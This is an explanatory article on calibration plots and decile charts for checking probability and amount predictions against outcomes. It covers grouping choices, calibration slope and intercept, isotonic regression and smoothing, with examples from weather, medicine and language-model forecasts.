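# Calibration plots and decile charts: checking predictions against observed outcomes

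## What does it mean for predictions to match what happens?

A calibration plot is a graph that compares predicted probabilities with what happened. It groups cases with similar predictions and shows how often the event occurred in each group. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. A decile chart does the same for predicted amounts, such as what a customer will spend next year or what a driver will cost an insurer. It sorts the cases from lowest to highest prediction, divides them into ten groups of equal size (deciles), and shows each group's average prediction beside its average outcome. The forecaster can be a person, a statistical formula or a machine-learning system, since both charts use only the predictions and the outcomes.

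Both charts work on groups because a single case is weak evidence of whether a forecast was right. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one refutes the forecast. One day's weather can refute only forecasts of 0% and 100%. A wet day does favor a rival forecast of 60% by a factor of two, but if both forecasters repeat their forecasts the next day and it stays dry, most of that advantage disappears.

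Checking whether probabilities match what happens takes many cases. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of early research on how well people judge probabilities, point out that one false statement does not discredit the person who gave it a probability of .7. But if that person gives .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turn out true, something is wrong with the judgments. The UK Met Office used to explain its forecasts this way, saying that over "a long run of days" with an 80% forecast, one would expect rain on about 80% of them (quoted in Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, *Classifier Calibration*, 2021). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that perfect agreement on a single case requires perfect accuracy, but a set of imperfect predictions can still agree well with its outcomes.

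Forecasts can be checked against outcomes without assuming that each day has a true probability of rain that the forecaster is trying to match. The statistician A. P. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, doubts that anyone could pick out a set of days identical in all relevant respects, or that two forecasters would agree on which days belonged in it. Grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave avoids this problem, because the days in a group need nothing else in common. The forecasts need not even concern the same kind of event. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a collection of 12,635 forecasts from 1958 that mixed wind direction, gusts, cloud, visibility and thunderstorms, all on one scale from 0 to 1.

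### One definition for events and for amounts

Write Y for the outcome of a yes-or-no event, with Y = 1 if it happens and Y = 0 if it does not, and write p for the predicted probability. The predictions are calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that the forecaster uses. The upright bar means "given": among the cases with prediction p, the event happens in a share p of them. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, gloss the property as being able to accept predictions at face value.

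For an amount, let m be the prediction. The predictions are calibrated if

E[Y | m] = m

where E stands for the mean. Among all the customers for whom a shop predicts spending of $200, mean spending is $200. Some of them may spend nothing and one may spend $3,000. The definition constrains only their average.

These look like two definitions, but the one for events is a special case of the one for amounts. The mean of a set of zeros and ones is the share of ones: if it rains on three days out of ten, the mean of Y is (3 × 1 + 7 × 0) / 10 = 0.3. In symbols,

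E[Y | p] = 1 × P(Y = 1 | p) + 0 × P(Y = 0 | p) = P(Y = 1 | p).

Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, relies on this identity to explain how meteorologists check rain forecasts. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, build a general theory that includes probability forecasts for yes-or-no events as a simple special case, and they distinguish several stronger and weaker kinds of calibration for forecasts that give a whole distribution of possible amounts. Because of the identity, a calibration plot and a decile chart test forecasts for the same property, but averages of amounts can be much noisier than averages of yes-or-no outcomes. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), which never exceeds one quarter, while the variance of an amount has no such limit, and one insurance claim can be larger than a thousand others combined.

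Neither formula means much until someone defines what counts as Y. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, in which it was unclear whether the forecasters meant to count a trace of precipitation, less than a hundredth of an inch. The analysts scored the forecasts both ways. With traces included, the six-hour forecasts looked very good and the twelve-hour forecasts looked too low. With traces left out, the six-hour forecasts looked too high and the twelve-hour forecasts looked very good.

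### The overall average, each level, and telling cases apart

People who call a set of predictions "accurate" may have any of several properties in mind. An invented example keeps them apart. Take 100 days, of which 50 are unsettled and 50 settled. It rains on 30 of the unsettled days (60%) and on 10 of the settled ones (20%), so the base rate, the share of all days with rain, is 40%. Four forecasters cover the same days:

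| Forecaster | Forecast on unsettled days (60% wet) | Forecast on settled days (20% wet) | Average forecast (40% wet) | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Overconfident | 75% | 5% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Halved | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.71 |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |

The weakest requirement is that the average prediction match the overall outcome rate. The overconfident forecaster meets it, with an average forecast of 40% and rain on 40% of days, but only because forecasts that are 15 points too high on unsettled days offset forecasts that are 15 points too low on settled ones. Calibration requires predictions to match outcomes at every level of prediction, and if they do, they also match when the levels are pooled. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) treat agreement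 of the overall averages, "mean calibration", as the weakest form of calibration and agreement at each level as a stricter one.

Discrimination is how well the predictions separate cases with high outcomes from cases with low ones. The last column of the table measures it by concordance, the probability that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so the halved forecaster scores as well as the matched one despite predicting half as much rain as fell. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would not change its discrimination, even though no patient would then seem to be at risk.

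With real forecasts too, comparing only the average probability with the observed frequency can favor the less informative set. Brown tabulates experimental forecasts of icing conditions for aircraft near large US cities. The longer-range outlooks gave an average probability of 0.52, and icing occurred in 0.52 of the cases. The short-term forecasts were clearly too high, averaging 0.46 against an observed frequency of 0.35. But they were much better at telling icing from no icing, averaging 0.66 when icing occurred and 0.37 when it did not, compared with 0.59 and 0.45 for the outlooks.

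The forecaster in the bottom row says 40% every day. This forecaster is calibrated, because the observed frequency matches the only prediction made. But the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. The same problem arises with predictions of amounts. An insurer who predicts the average loss for every driver would collect the right total in premiums but not know whom to charge more.

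A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the base rate beforehand or using any meteorology. Dawid considers one who counts r wet days among the first n and gives (r + 1) / (n + 2) as the probability that the next day will be wet. If the share of wet days settles at some value, the forecasts settle at the same value, and in the long run they are calibrated.

A forecaster at the opposite extreme, who says only 0% or 100% and is always right, is also calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg rank calibrated forecasters between these two extremes by refinement, which is roughly how far their forecasts spread towards 0 and 1. Averaging the forecasts of two calibrated forecasters can produce miscalibrated ones. If we average the perfect forecaster's predictions with those of the base-rate forecaster in the example above, we get 70% on every wet day and 20% on every dry day. These averages separate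 wet days from dry ones perfectly, but they are miscalibrated because it rains on all of the 70% days and none of the 20% days.

Calibration is useful but doesn't measure knowledge, so a chart that shows it should also show discrimination. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) print separate numbers for miscalibration and discrimination on the plot. Gneiting and Resin do the same for predictions of amounts. They compare two sets of predictions of butterfly numbers (on a logarithmic scale), one from a simple baseline model and one from a regression. Both sets were well calibrated, but the regression discriminated considerably better.

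### The mean is not the typical case

The definition for amounts uses the mean, which can be far from the usual outcome when outcomes are skewed. If 950 of 1,000 insurance policies have no claim in a year and the other 50 have claims averaging $4,000, the mean loss is $200 per policy and the median, the middle value, is zero. A prediction of $200 is too high for 95% of the policies, but it is the right number for setting premiums because an insurer that charged the median would collect nothing and owe $200,000.

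Gneiting and Resin distinguish calibration for the mean from calibration for the median by what has to balance. Calibration for the mean requires overpredictions and underpredictions to cancel out in total size, while calibration for the median requires half of the outcomes to lie on each side of the prediction, however far away. A forecaster can be calibrated for one and badly off for the other. For example, predicting zero for every policy is a good median forecast, but it would fail a decile chart completely. That failure would not be evidence about the forecaster's skill, because the chart checks means and the forecaster was predicting medians.

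The mismatch arises easily. A model trained to minimize absolute errors tends to predict the median, while one trained to minimize squared errors tends to predict the mean. Predicting logarithms can cause a similar mismatch. If a customer is equally likely to spend $10 or $1,000, the mean of the base-ten logarithms is 2, which converts back to $100, but mean spending is $505. A model can therefore be calibrated for the logarithm of spending and still give predictions that are far too low when converted back to dollars.

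### Why the check needs fresh cases

Predictions easily match outcomes on the data used to fit the model. A regression tree, for example, sorts past customers into groups by their characteristics and predicts the mean spending of each group. On those same customers, E[Y | m] = m holds exactly, however the groups are chosen, because each prediction is an average of the outcomes it is compared with. If each group contains only one customer, discrimination is perfect too. Ordinary least-squares regression with a constant term also reproduces the overall average of the data it was fitted to. These matches are guaranteed by the fitting method, so they are not evidence that the predictions will match next year's customers.

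Modelers therefore check predictions against hold-out data, cases they set aside and did not use to fit the model. Holding back some of the original cases shows whether the model has learned more than the accidents of its sample. It does not show whether the model will work in another place or a later year, and for that Van Calster and colleagues call for outside data. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, 434 had malignant tumors, 23% more than the sum of the predicted probabilities. The model still ranked the new patients very well, with a concordance of 0.91, but it underestimated their risks on average.

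### Where the charts came from

The idea and most of the early data came from weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, attached a weight to each of his predictions. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results for 1,951 of them: 98.5% of those he marked "almost certain" came true, 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. Murphy (1998) notes in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* that parts of the reasoning are older, though historians long considered this the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts. By 1920 Hallenbeck had grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges of probability and tabulated how often it rained in each; Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce his table. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according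 to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, which produced far more records than any other field had. For one set from 1967–68, with more than 16,800 forecasts for the period just ahead, Lichtenstein and colleagues report an average gap of 0.03 between the forecast probability and the observed frequency. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from similar American programs that forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

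Around 1980 the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow proposed a statistical test that sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into ten equal groups and compares expected with observed events in each. Direct marketers also used tenths, to work out how far down a mailing list it was profitable to go. If 2% of the whole list responds to an offer and 6% of the top tenth does, that tenth has a lift of 3 and contains 30% of all responders. A gain chart adds up these percentages from one tenth to the next. Lift and gain charts use only the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted response rate would leave them unchanged. A decile chart uses the same sorted tenths but also shows the average prediction in each, which makes such an error visible.

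## How is a calibration plot for yes-or-no outcomes built and read?

A calibration plot starts from two columns of data: the probability the forecaster gave for each case, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the event happened. To build the plot:

1. Collect the predictions and outcomes, using hold-out data if a fitted model made the predictions.
2. Sort the cases from the lowest prediction to the highest.
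3. Divide the sorted cases into groups with similar predictions.
4. In each group, average the predictions, and divide the number of events by the number of cases to get the observed frequency.
5. Plot one point per group, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.
6. Add the diagonal, where the two are equal, and a histogram of the predictions underneath.

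Only step 3 leaves much room for choice, and different groupings of the same data can look quite different.

Each point is plotted at its group's average prediction because that is where a calibrated forecaster's point would fall on the diagonal. If the predictions are calibrated, the expected number of events in a group is the sum of its predictions, so the expected frequency is their average. Suppose a group covers forecasts from 0% to 10%, but most of them are near 1% and their average is 2%. If the forecaster is calibrated, the event will happen in about 2% of these cases. The point will lie on the diagonal if it is plotted at 2%, but plotting it at the midpoint of the range, 5%, would put it below the diagonal and make the forecaster seem to have exaggerated the risk. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), which tests an AI system for predicting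 storms, uses group averages because the system's probabilities cluster near zero and the groups have unequal widths.

Observed frequency goes on the vertical axis because people who hear a forecast of "30%" want to know how often it rains after such forecasts. Grouping days by outcome would instead show the average forecast on wet and dry days, and even a calibrated forecaster would miss the diagonal. In the rain example, the matched forecaster's average forecast was 50% on wet days and 33% on dry ones. The difference reflects discrimination. Only a forecaster who gave every day a correct forecast of 0% or 100% would average 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones.

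The histogram shows how many cases are behind each point, since a point based on ten cases looks the same as one based on a million. In one set of rain forecasts in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026), the 30% group has about 2 million forecasts, the 90% group about 59,000 and the 100% group only 276. Some plots use the size of the points to show this instead, as in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). The histogram also shows how far the forecasts are from the base rate, which meteorologists call sharpness. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, suggest drawing separate histograms for people who had the event and people who did not. They also recommend a square plot with undistorted axes, because stretching one axis can hide miscalibration.

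### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has a model that predicts, for each of 1,000 appointments, the probability that the patient will miss it. The clinic sorts the appointments by prediction and cuts the list into five groups of 200.

| Group | Mean prediction | Expected misses | Actual misses | Observed frequency | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
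| 2 | 0.15 | 30 | 36 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 60 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 110 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 170 | 148 | 0.74 | −0.11 |
| All | 0.380 | 380 | 364 | 0.364 | −0.016 |

The totals in the bottom row are close, with 380 missed appointments predicted and 364 observed, because the errors in the low and high groups offset each other, as the overconfident rain forecaster's did. The two lowest groups had 16 more missed appointments than predicted, and the two highest had 32 fewer.

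The first two points lie above the diagonal, the third lies on it, and the last two lie below it. From the first group to the last, the average prediction rises by 0.80 but the observed frequency rises by only 0.64, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. The model ranks the groups correctly, but its forecasts are too extreme because its low predictions are too low and its high ones are too high.

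If the clinic double-books every appointment in the top group, it expects 30 of the 200 patients to turn up, but 52 do. The bottom group's error looks smaller on the plot, at 5 percentage points against 11, but those patients miss appointments at twice the predicted rate. A calibration plot shows differences, not ratios, so for rare events a large proportional error can sit very close to the diagonal.

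### The standard shapes

If the whole curve lies above the diagonal, events happen more often than predicted at every level of predicted probability. Van Calster and colleagues' curve for ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, lies above the diagonal almost everywhere. The likely cause is usually a difference in the base rate between the cases used to build the model and the cases used to check it.

A curve off the diagonal may not reflect an avoidable mistake, though, because it depends on the period as well as the forecaster. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four language models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. For the result that each model thought most likely, all four curves lay above the diagonal. But the betting market also underestimated favorites, and those it gave about a 62% chance won 78% of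 the time. There were fewer upsets than the market's odds implied, and the models' probabilities followed the market's closely.

A curve wholly below the diagonal means the forecasts are too high at every level. For example, developers who always underestimate how long their projects take would produce such a curve if they gave probabilities of finishing on time.

A curve that is too flat, as in the clinic example, crosses the diagonal from above to below. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to checking seasonal forecasts, illustrates this shape with forecasts that a season's temperature will be in the top fifth of its range. When the forecast probability is 65%, the event happens closer to 55% of the time. Statistical models fitted to few events often produce such a curve, because they treat chance patterns in the sample as real differences between cases. *Leakage,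 Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of language models that predicted whether cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials.

The opposite shape, a curve steeper than the diagonal, comes from forecasts that stay too close to the base rate. The low forecasts are too high and the high ones are too low, so the forecaster could make both more extreme. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives an example from the language model Qwen, using rescaled probabilities. In one group of English questions, Qwen's confidence in its answers averaged 45%, and it was right 36% of the time. In another, its confidence averaged 83%, and it was right 92% of the time. The points between those two climb more steeply than the diagonal, and only a group of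 19 questions at the far left breaks the pattern.

Many authors call points below the diagonal "overconfident" and points above it "underconfident". These labels work if the horizontal axis shows the forecaster's confidence in its own answer, as in the World Cup plot, but they can mislead if it shows the probability of an event. The clinic's lowest group lies above the diagonal, so it would be called underconfident. Yet predicting a 5% chance of a missed appointment when the true chance is 10% means being too confident that the patient will come. The terms "too high", "too low", "too extreme" and "too cautious" are safer descriptions of the predictions.

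### Calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers summarize how far a curve is shifted and tilted. Both use log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.80 has odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.85 has 1.73, and 0.05 has −2.94. The analyst takes the individual cases, without grouping them, and uses logistic regression to fit

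log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the prediction).

Calibrated predictions give a = 0 and b = 1. The fitted b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme and the curve is too flat, while a slope above 1 means the predictions are too cautious and the curve is too steep.

For the calibration intercept, the analyst fits the equation again with b held at 1, so that only a can change. The result is the shift in log-odds that would make the expected number of events equal the actual number. A positive intercept means the predictions are too low on average, and a negative one means they are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the shift would multiply every patient's odds by about 2.2, raising a predicted risk of 20% to 36%.

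The intercept from the first fit, where b is free, is the log-odds of the event when the prediction is 50%, not the average shift.

For the clinic, treating every prediction as equal to its group's average gives a calibration slope of about 0.72 and a calibration intercept of about −0.11. (The points on the plot lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.80. The two slopes differ because one is in log-odds and the other in probabilities.) The intercept is close to zero because the totals nearly agree, and the slope picks up the tilt that they conceal. Real models show why it takes both a measure of shift and a measure of tilt:

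| Predictions | Actual events ÷ expected events | Calibration slope | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments (invented) | 0.96 | 0.72 | Too flat |
| Death within 30 days of a heart attack | 1.01 | 0.72 | Falls below the diagonal at high risks |
| Breast cancer returning within five years | 1.27 | 1.10 | Mostly above the diagonal |
| Malignant ovarian tumor (ADNEX) | 1.23 | 0.93 | Almost all above the diagonal |

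The heart attack and breast cancer models come from Riley and colleagues. The heart attack model would pass a check of the totals alone, and the breast cancer model might pass if someone checked only the slope.

Even together, the two numbers don't show where on the curve the predictions are off. The heart attack model's plot shows good agreement for risks up to about 15% and overestimates only above 20%, which can't be seen from its slope of 0.72 alone. Riley and colleagues argue that the model could still be useful, because the decisions that depend on it are likely to be made at risks of around 5% to 10%. Treatment would probably be the same for a high risk as for a very high one.

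The same equation can correct predictions. With both a and b fitted, the clinic's 0.05 becomes about 0.09 and its 0.85 becomes about 0.74. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. In the study of cancer trials, it reduced the mean squared error of DeepSeek's forecasts from 0.223 to 0.148. Predicting the base rate for every trial had an error of 0.193, so the forecasts were worse than the base rate until they were corrected. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% need adjustment first, because their log-odds are infinite.

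### A language model's forecasts of its own success

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers left out eight conjectures that someone had already settled before the model gave its probabilities, and five whose statements turned out to be faulty. The other 87 gave these results:

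| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated probability | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

It helps to check first how many conjectures are in each group. Nearly half are in the lowest group, and the highest group has only one, so its point could only have landed at 0 or 1 and is almost no evidence about calibration. The left half of the plot is empty because the model chose only conjectures to which it gave at least a 50% chance. This selection doesn't explain the poor results, since a calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts should come true 60% of the time whether or not the plot includes its 10% forecasts. But the plot cannot show how the model would do on conjectures to which it gave less than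 a 50% chance.

All five points are far below the diagonal. The stated probabilities add up to about 54 successes, but the model had 9, a gap much too large to be bad luck. Excluding the single conjecture at 90%, the points climb about as steeply as the diagonal, roughly 50 percentage points below it. Between the first group and the fourth, the stated probability rises by 30 percentage points and the success rate by 33. The miscalibration is therefore mostly a downward shift. The group averages imply a calibration intercept of about −2.8, which is equivalent to dividing the model's stated odds by 16. This correction would change a stated 82.5% to about 23% and a stated 52.5% to about 6%.

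The model's probabilities were therefore poorly calibrated, but they still ranked the conjectures informatively. The concordance was 0.71, as high as that of the matched forecaster in the rain example. The model settled 4 (24%) of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, compared with 5 (7%) of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide what to try first, while ignoring the probabilities themselves. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. It reduced the conjecture to which it gave 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

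The result depends on what counts as an event, as with the traces of rain in Hartford. The researchers did not count two of the model's other answers, which exploited conditions missing from the written problem. Counting every settled conjecture on the original list gives 13 out of 100, still far below the average stated probability of 62%. The attempts also had no fixed budget, although the model had chosen conjectures that it predicted it would settle in one or two sessions.

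Language models are much better calibrated when they forecast public events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested recent models on 287 questions about topics such as economic statistics and company earnings. The average gap between prediction and observed frequency, weighted by group size, was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.513 for the conjectures. The gaps for the two models differed even though the models were about equally accurate.

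Before reading a calibration plot, it helps to check that the model's numbers are the quantity named on the axis. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Each model had to answer yes or no and state its probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that "no" instead, because it gave a number below 50% only once, yet its answers were right 65% of the time when only 40% of the questions resolved to yes. The plot treated all its numbers as probabilities of "yes", and of the 104 questions where it gave 90% or more, only 34% resolved to yes. When it stated a number above 90%, its answer was wrong 28% of the time, which is still far too often but much better than the plot suggests.

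## How should the predictions be grouped?

Grouping is easy when a forecaster uses only a few probabilities. If a weather service rounds every rain forecast to the nearest 10%, the 30% days form one group, and the definition of calibration applies to it directly. But most statistical models give almost every case its own number, such as 0.2917 for one patient and 0.2921 for the next, so someone has to decide which predictions are close enough to average together. Wide groups can mix cases where the predictions are too high with cases where they are too low, while narrow groups contain so few cases that luck largely determines where their points fall.

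### Equal width or equal size

Equal-width groups each cover an equal range of predicted probability, such as 0–10% or 10–20%, however many cases fall in each. Equal-size groups are made by sorting the cases by predicted probability and splitting them into groups with the same number of cases, such as ten groups of 100 from 1,000 cases. Van Calster and colleagues describe five or ten equal-size groups as typical, and the clinic example used five.

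If the predictions cover the scale evenly, the two methods give much the same plot. They differ most when the predictions crowd near zero, as they do for rare events. Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability of default for 10,000 loans (an invented example):

| Predicted probability | Loans | Mean prediction | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
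| Below 2% | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 64 | 0.8% |
| 2–10% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 26 | 2.6% |
| 10–30% | 800 | 15% | 120 | 160 | 20% |
| Above 30% | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 | 40% |

The predictions are off in every row, but with ten equal-width groups, 9,000 of the loans land in the 0–10% group, where the errors cancel. More of the safest loans default than predicted and fewer of the others do, so the group's average prediction and default rate are both 1%, and its point lies exactly on the diagonal. Seven groups share the 200 loans above 30%, an average of about 29 each, so a single default moves a point by more than three percentage points.

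With ten equal-size groups, eight of the points are in the bottom left corner of the plot, below 2%. The top group contains the riskiest 1,000 loans, with predictions from 10% to nearly 100%. The average prediction there is 24% and 24% of the loans default, so this point also lies on the diagonal, which hides the errors at the high end. Equal-width groups hide the errors at the low end instead.

*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts* has the same difficulty and uses a mixed rule. It sorts the forecasts into 101 narrow groups centered on 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, then merges neighboring groups into larger ones with roughly equal numbers of forecasts. No merged group may span more than 10 percentage points. According to the paper, equal-size grouping without this cap would put the few high forecasts into one misleadingly broad group. In the bank's case, the cap would split the top group into about nine,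 which would reveal the errors there, though some of the new groups would have few loans.

*Peeking into a black box, the fairness and generalizability*, a study of a model built on hospital data, divides the sorted predictions into groups of unequal size. It raises each decile cut point (0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9) to the power 1/5. The first cut moves from 0.1 to 0.1^(1/5) = 0.63, so the lowest group has 63% of the patients. The highest group has only 2%. This gives more detail about the highest predictions, but the analyst has to choose the exponent to suit the data.

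Language models cause a different problem because their stated confidences cluster on a few numbers. If a third of a model's answers have a stated confidence of 95%, ten groups of exactly equal size would have to split identical predictions between them. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measures how grouping affects expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap that Wang and colleagues reported for forecasts of public events. When models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, switching from equal-width to equal-size groups changed the ECE by up to 0.037, even though the answers and confidences were the same. On a scale from 0 to 20, the change was typically below 0.01.

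### How many groups?

The number of groups can matter as much as their type. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots the same 86 day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, with nine, ten and eleven equal-width groups. The three plots look drastically different. With ten groups, the curve spikes sharply upward at a forecast of about 25%, so a reader could conclude that forecasts near that value were far too low.

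The plots are unstable because the groups average fewer than ten forecasts each, and changing the number of groups moves the boundaries. A forecast of 21% shares a group with one of 12% when there are nine groups, but with one of 29% when there are ten. Moving one or two wet days across a boundary can shift a point a long way.

More data allow more groups, but the best number grows slowly. Suppose n cases go into m equal-size groups. Each group has n/m cases, so the variance of its observed frequency is proportional to m/n. The average also blurs any change in the true frequency within the group. The width of a group is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the squared error from blurring is proportional to 1/m². The total is about

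A × m/n + B/m²,

where A and B are constants that depend on the forecasts. The total is smallest when m is proportional to the cube root of n, so a thousand times as many cases justify only ten times as many groups. The formula does not give an exact number, because nobody knows A and B in advance. If we simply take the cube root and round up, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do in one of their simulations, we get 5 groups for the 86 Niamey forecasts and 10 groups for 1,000 cases. They also point out that an analyst who always uses the same number of groups will in general not recover the true curve, however many cases arrive.

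Dividing patients into ten groups can obscure a model's errors even in a large sample. Riley and colleagues tested the heart attack model on 38,642 patients, or nearly 3,900 per group, so chance has little effect on the points. The model overestimates risk when its predictions exceed 20%, but nine of the ten groups lie below that level. The tenth has an average prediction of about 40%, and the grouped plot ends there, although some patients had predictions close to 100%. A smoothed curve through the individual patients extends further and shows that, for predictions above 30%, the actual risks were about 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted.

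Riley and colleagues warn that "grouping can be gamed," for example by changing the number of groups. A researcher can try several groupings and keep the plot whose points lie closest to the diagonal. This makes the predictions look better calibrated, even if the researcher doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Choosing the grouping before looking at the outcomes prevents this, but averaging over a wide group still hides detail. Riley and colleagues therefore want every calibration plot to include a smoothed curve, with grouped points only as a supplement.

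### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression takes the group boundaries from the data. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises, and it finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the outcomes. The usual method is called pooling adjacent violators. It starts with each case in a group of its own and merges neighboring groups wherever the observed frequency falls. Take six cases whose outcomes, in order of prediction, are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1:

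1. The second case has a frequency of 1 and the third has 0. Merging them gives both a frequency of 1/2.
2. The fourth case has a frequency of 0, which is below 1/2. Merging it with the previous two gives all three a frequency of 1/3.
3. The sequence is now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. It never falls, so the procedure stops.

If the six predictions were 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the curve would be flat at 33% between predictions of 20% and 40%. Each flat stretch is a group, and its height is the observed frequency in that group.

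Dimitriadis and colleagues call the resulting plot a CORP diagram, which stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on pooling adjacent violators. They also applied it to rain forecasts for Niamey from a set of 52 weather simulations, where the forecast is the share of simulations that produce rain. When 9 to 20 simulations produced rain (17% to 38%), it rained on 12.5% of the days. When 21 to 42 produced rain (40% to 81%), it rained on 48% of the days. The calculation determines these ranges, so anyone who repeats it will get the same ones.

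This makes the diagram useful for comparing forecasters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses it for day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. Forecasts from the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin were too high, with curves below the diagonal, while those from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were very well calibrated.

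In the 2020 paper's simulations, isotonic regression came closer to the true curve than every grouping rule tested, at every sample size. The rules included 5, 10 and 50 fixed groups and the cube-root rule. However, all the simulated forecasts were calibrated, so the true curve always rose, as isotonic regression assumes.

Isotonic regression can mislead when the event becomes less common as predictions rise. Suppose the event happens in 70% of the cases with low predictions and 30% of an equal number with high ones. Isotonic regression merges them all into one flat line at 50%, the same plot it would produce for predictions that contain no information. Yet these predictions are informative, since reversing them would rank the cases correctly. Plotting the low and high predictions as two separate groups would show the problem.

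The ends of the curve are also unreliable. In the six-case example, the curve starts at 0 because of a single case. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) therefore recommends merging the smallest groups at each end. Wüthrich also notes that noisy data can leave only a few wide steps. The true frequency is unlikely to jump where the curve does, so the exact position of a jump means little. *CalArena* (2026), a comparison of methods for correcting predictions, includes a variant called centered isotonic regression, which replaces most of the flat stretches with sloping lines. Despite these problems, Wüthrich recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration, including for predicted amounts such as insurance losses.

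### Smoothed curves

A smoothed curve has no fixed groups. It estimates the observed frequency at each prediction from the cases nearby. The best-known method is loess, or local regression. To find the height of the curve at a prediction of 30%, the analyst:

1. takes the cases with predictions closest to 30%, often 10% or 20% of the whole sample;
2. gives the closest cases the most weight;
3. fits a straight line or a simple curve to their outcomes by weighted least squares;
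4. reads off its height at 30%.

The analyst then repeats this across the range of predictions. A common weight is (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is a case's distance from 30% and D is the distance from 30% to the edge of the window. A case at 30% gets a weight of 1, a case halfway to the edge gets 0.67, and a case at the edge gets 0. Cases therefore enter and leave gradually as the window moves, so no single boundary can change the plot as it did at Niamey.

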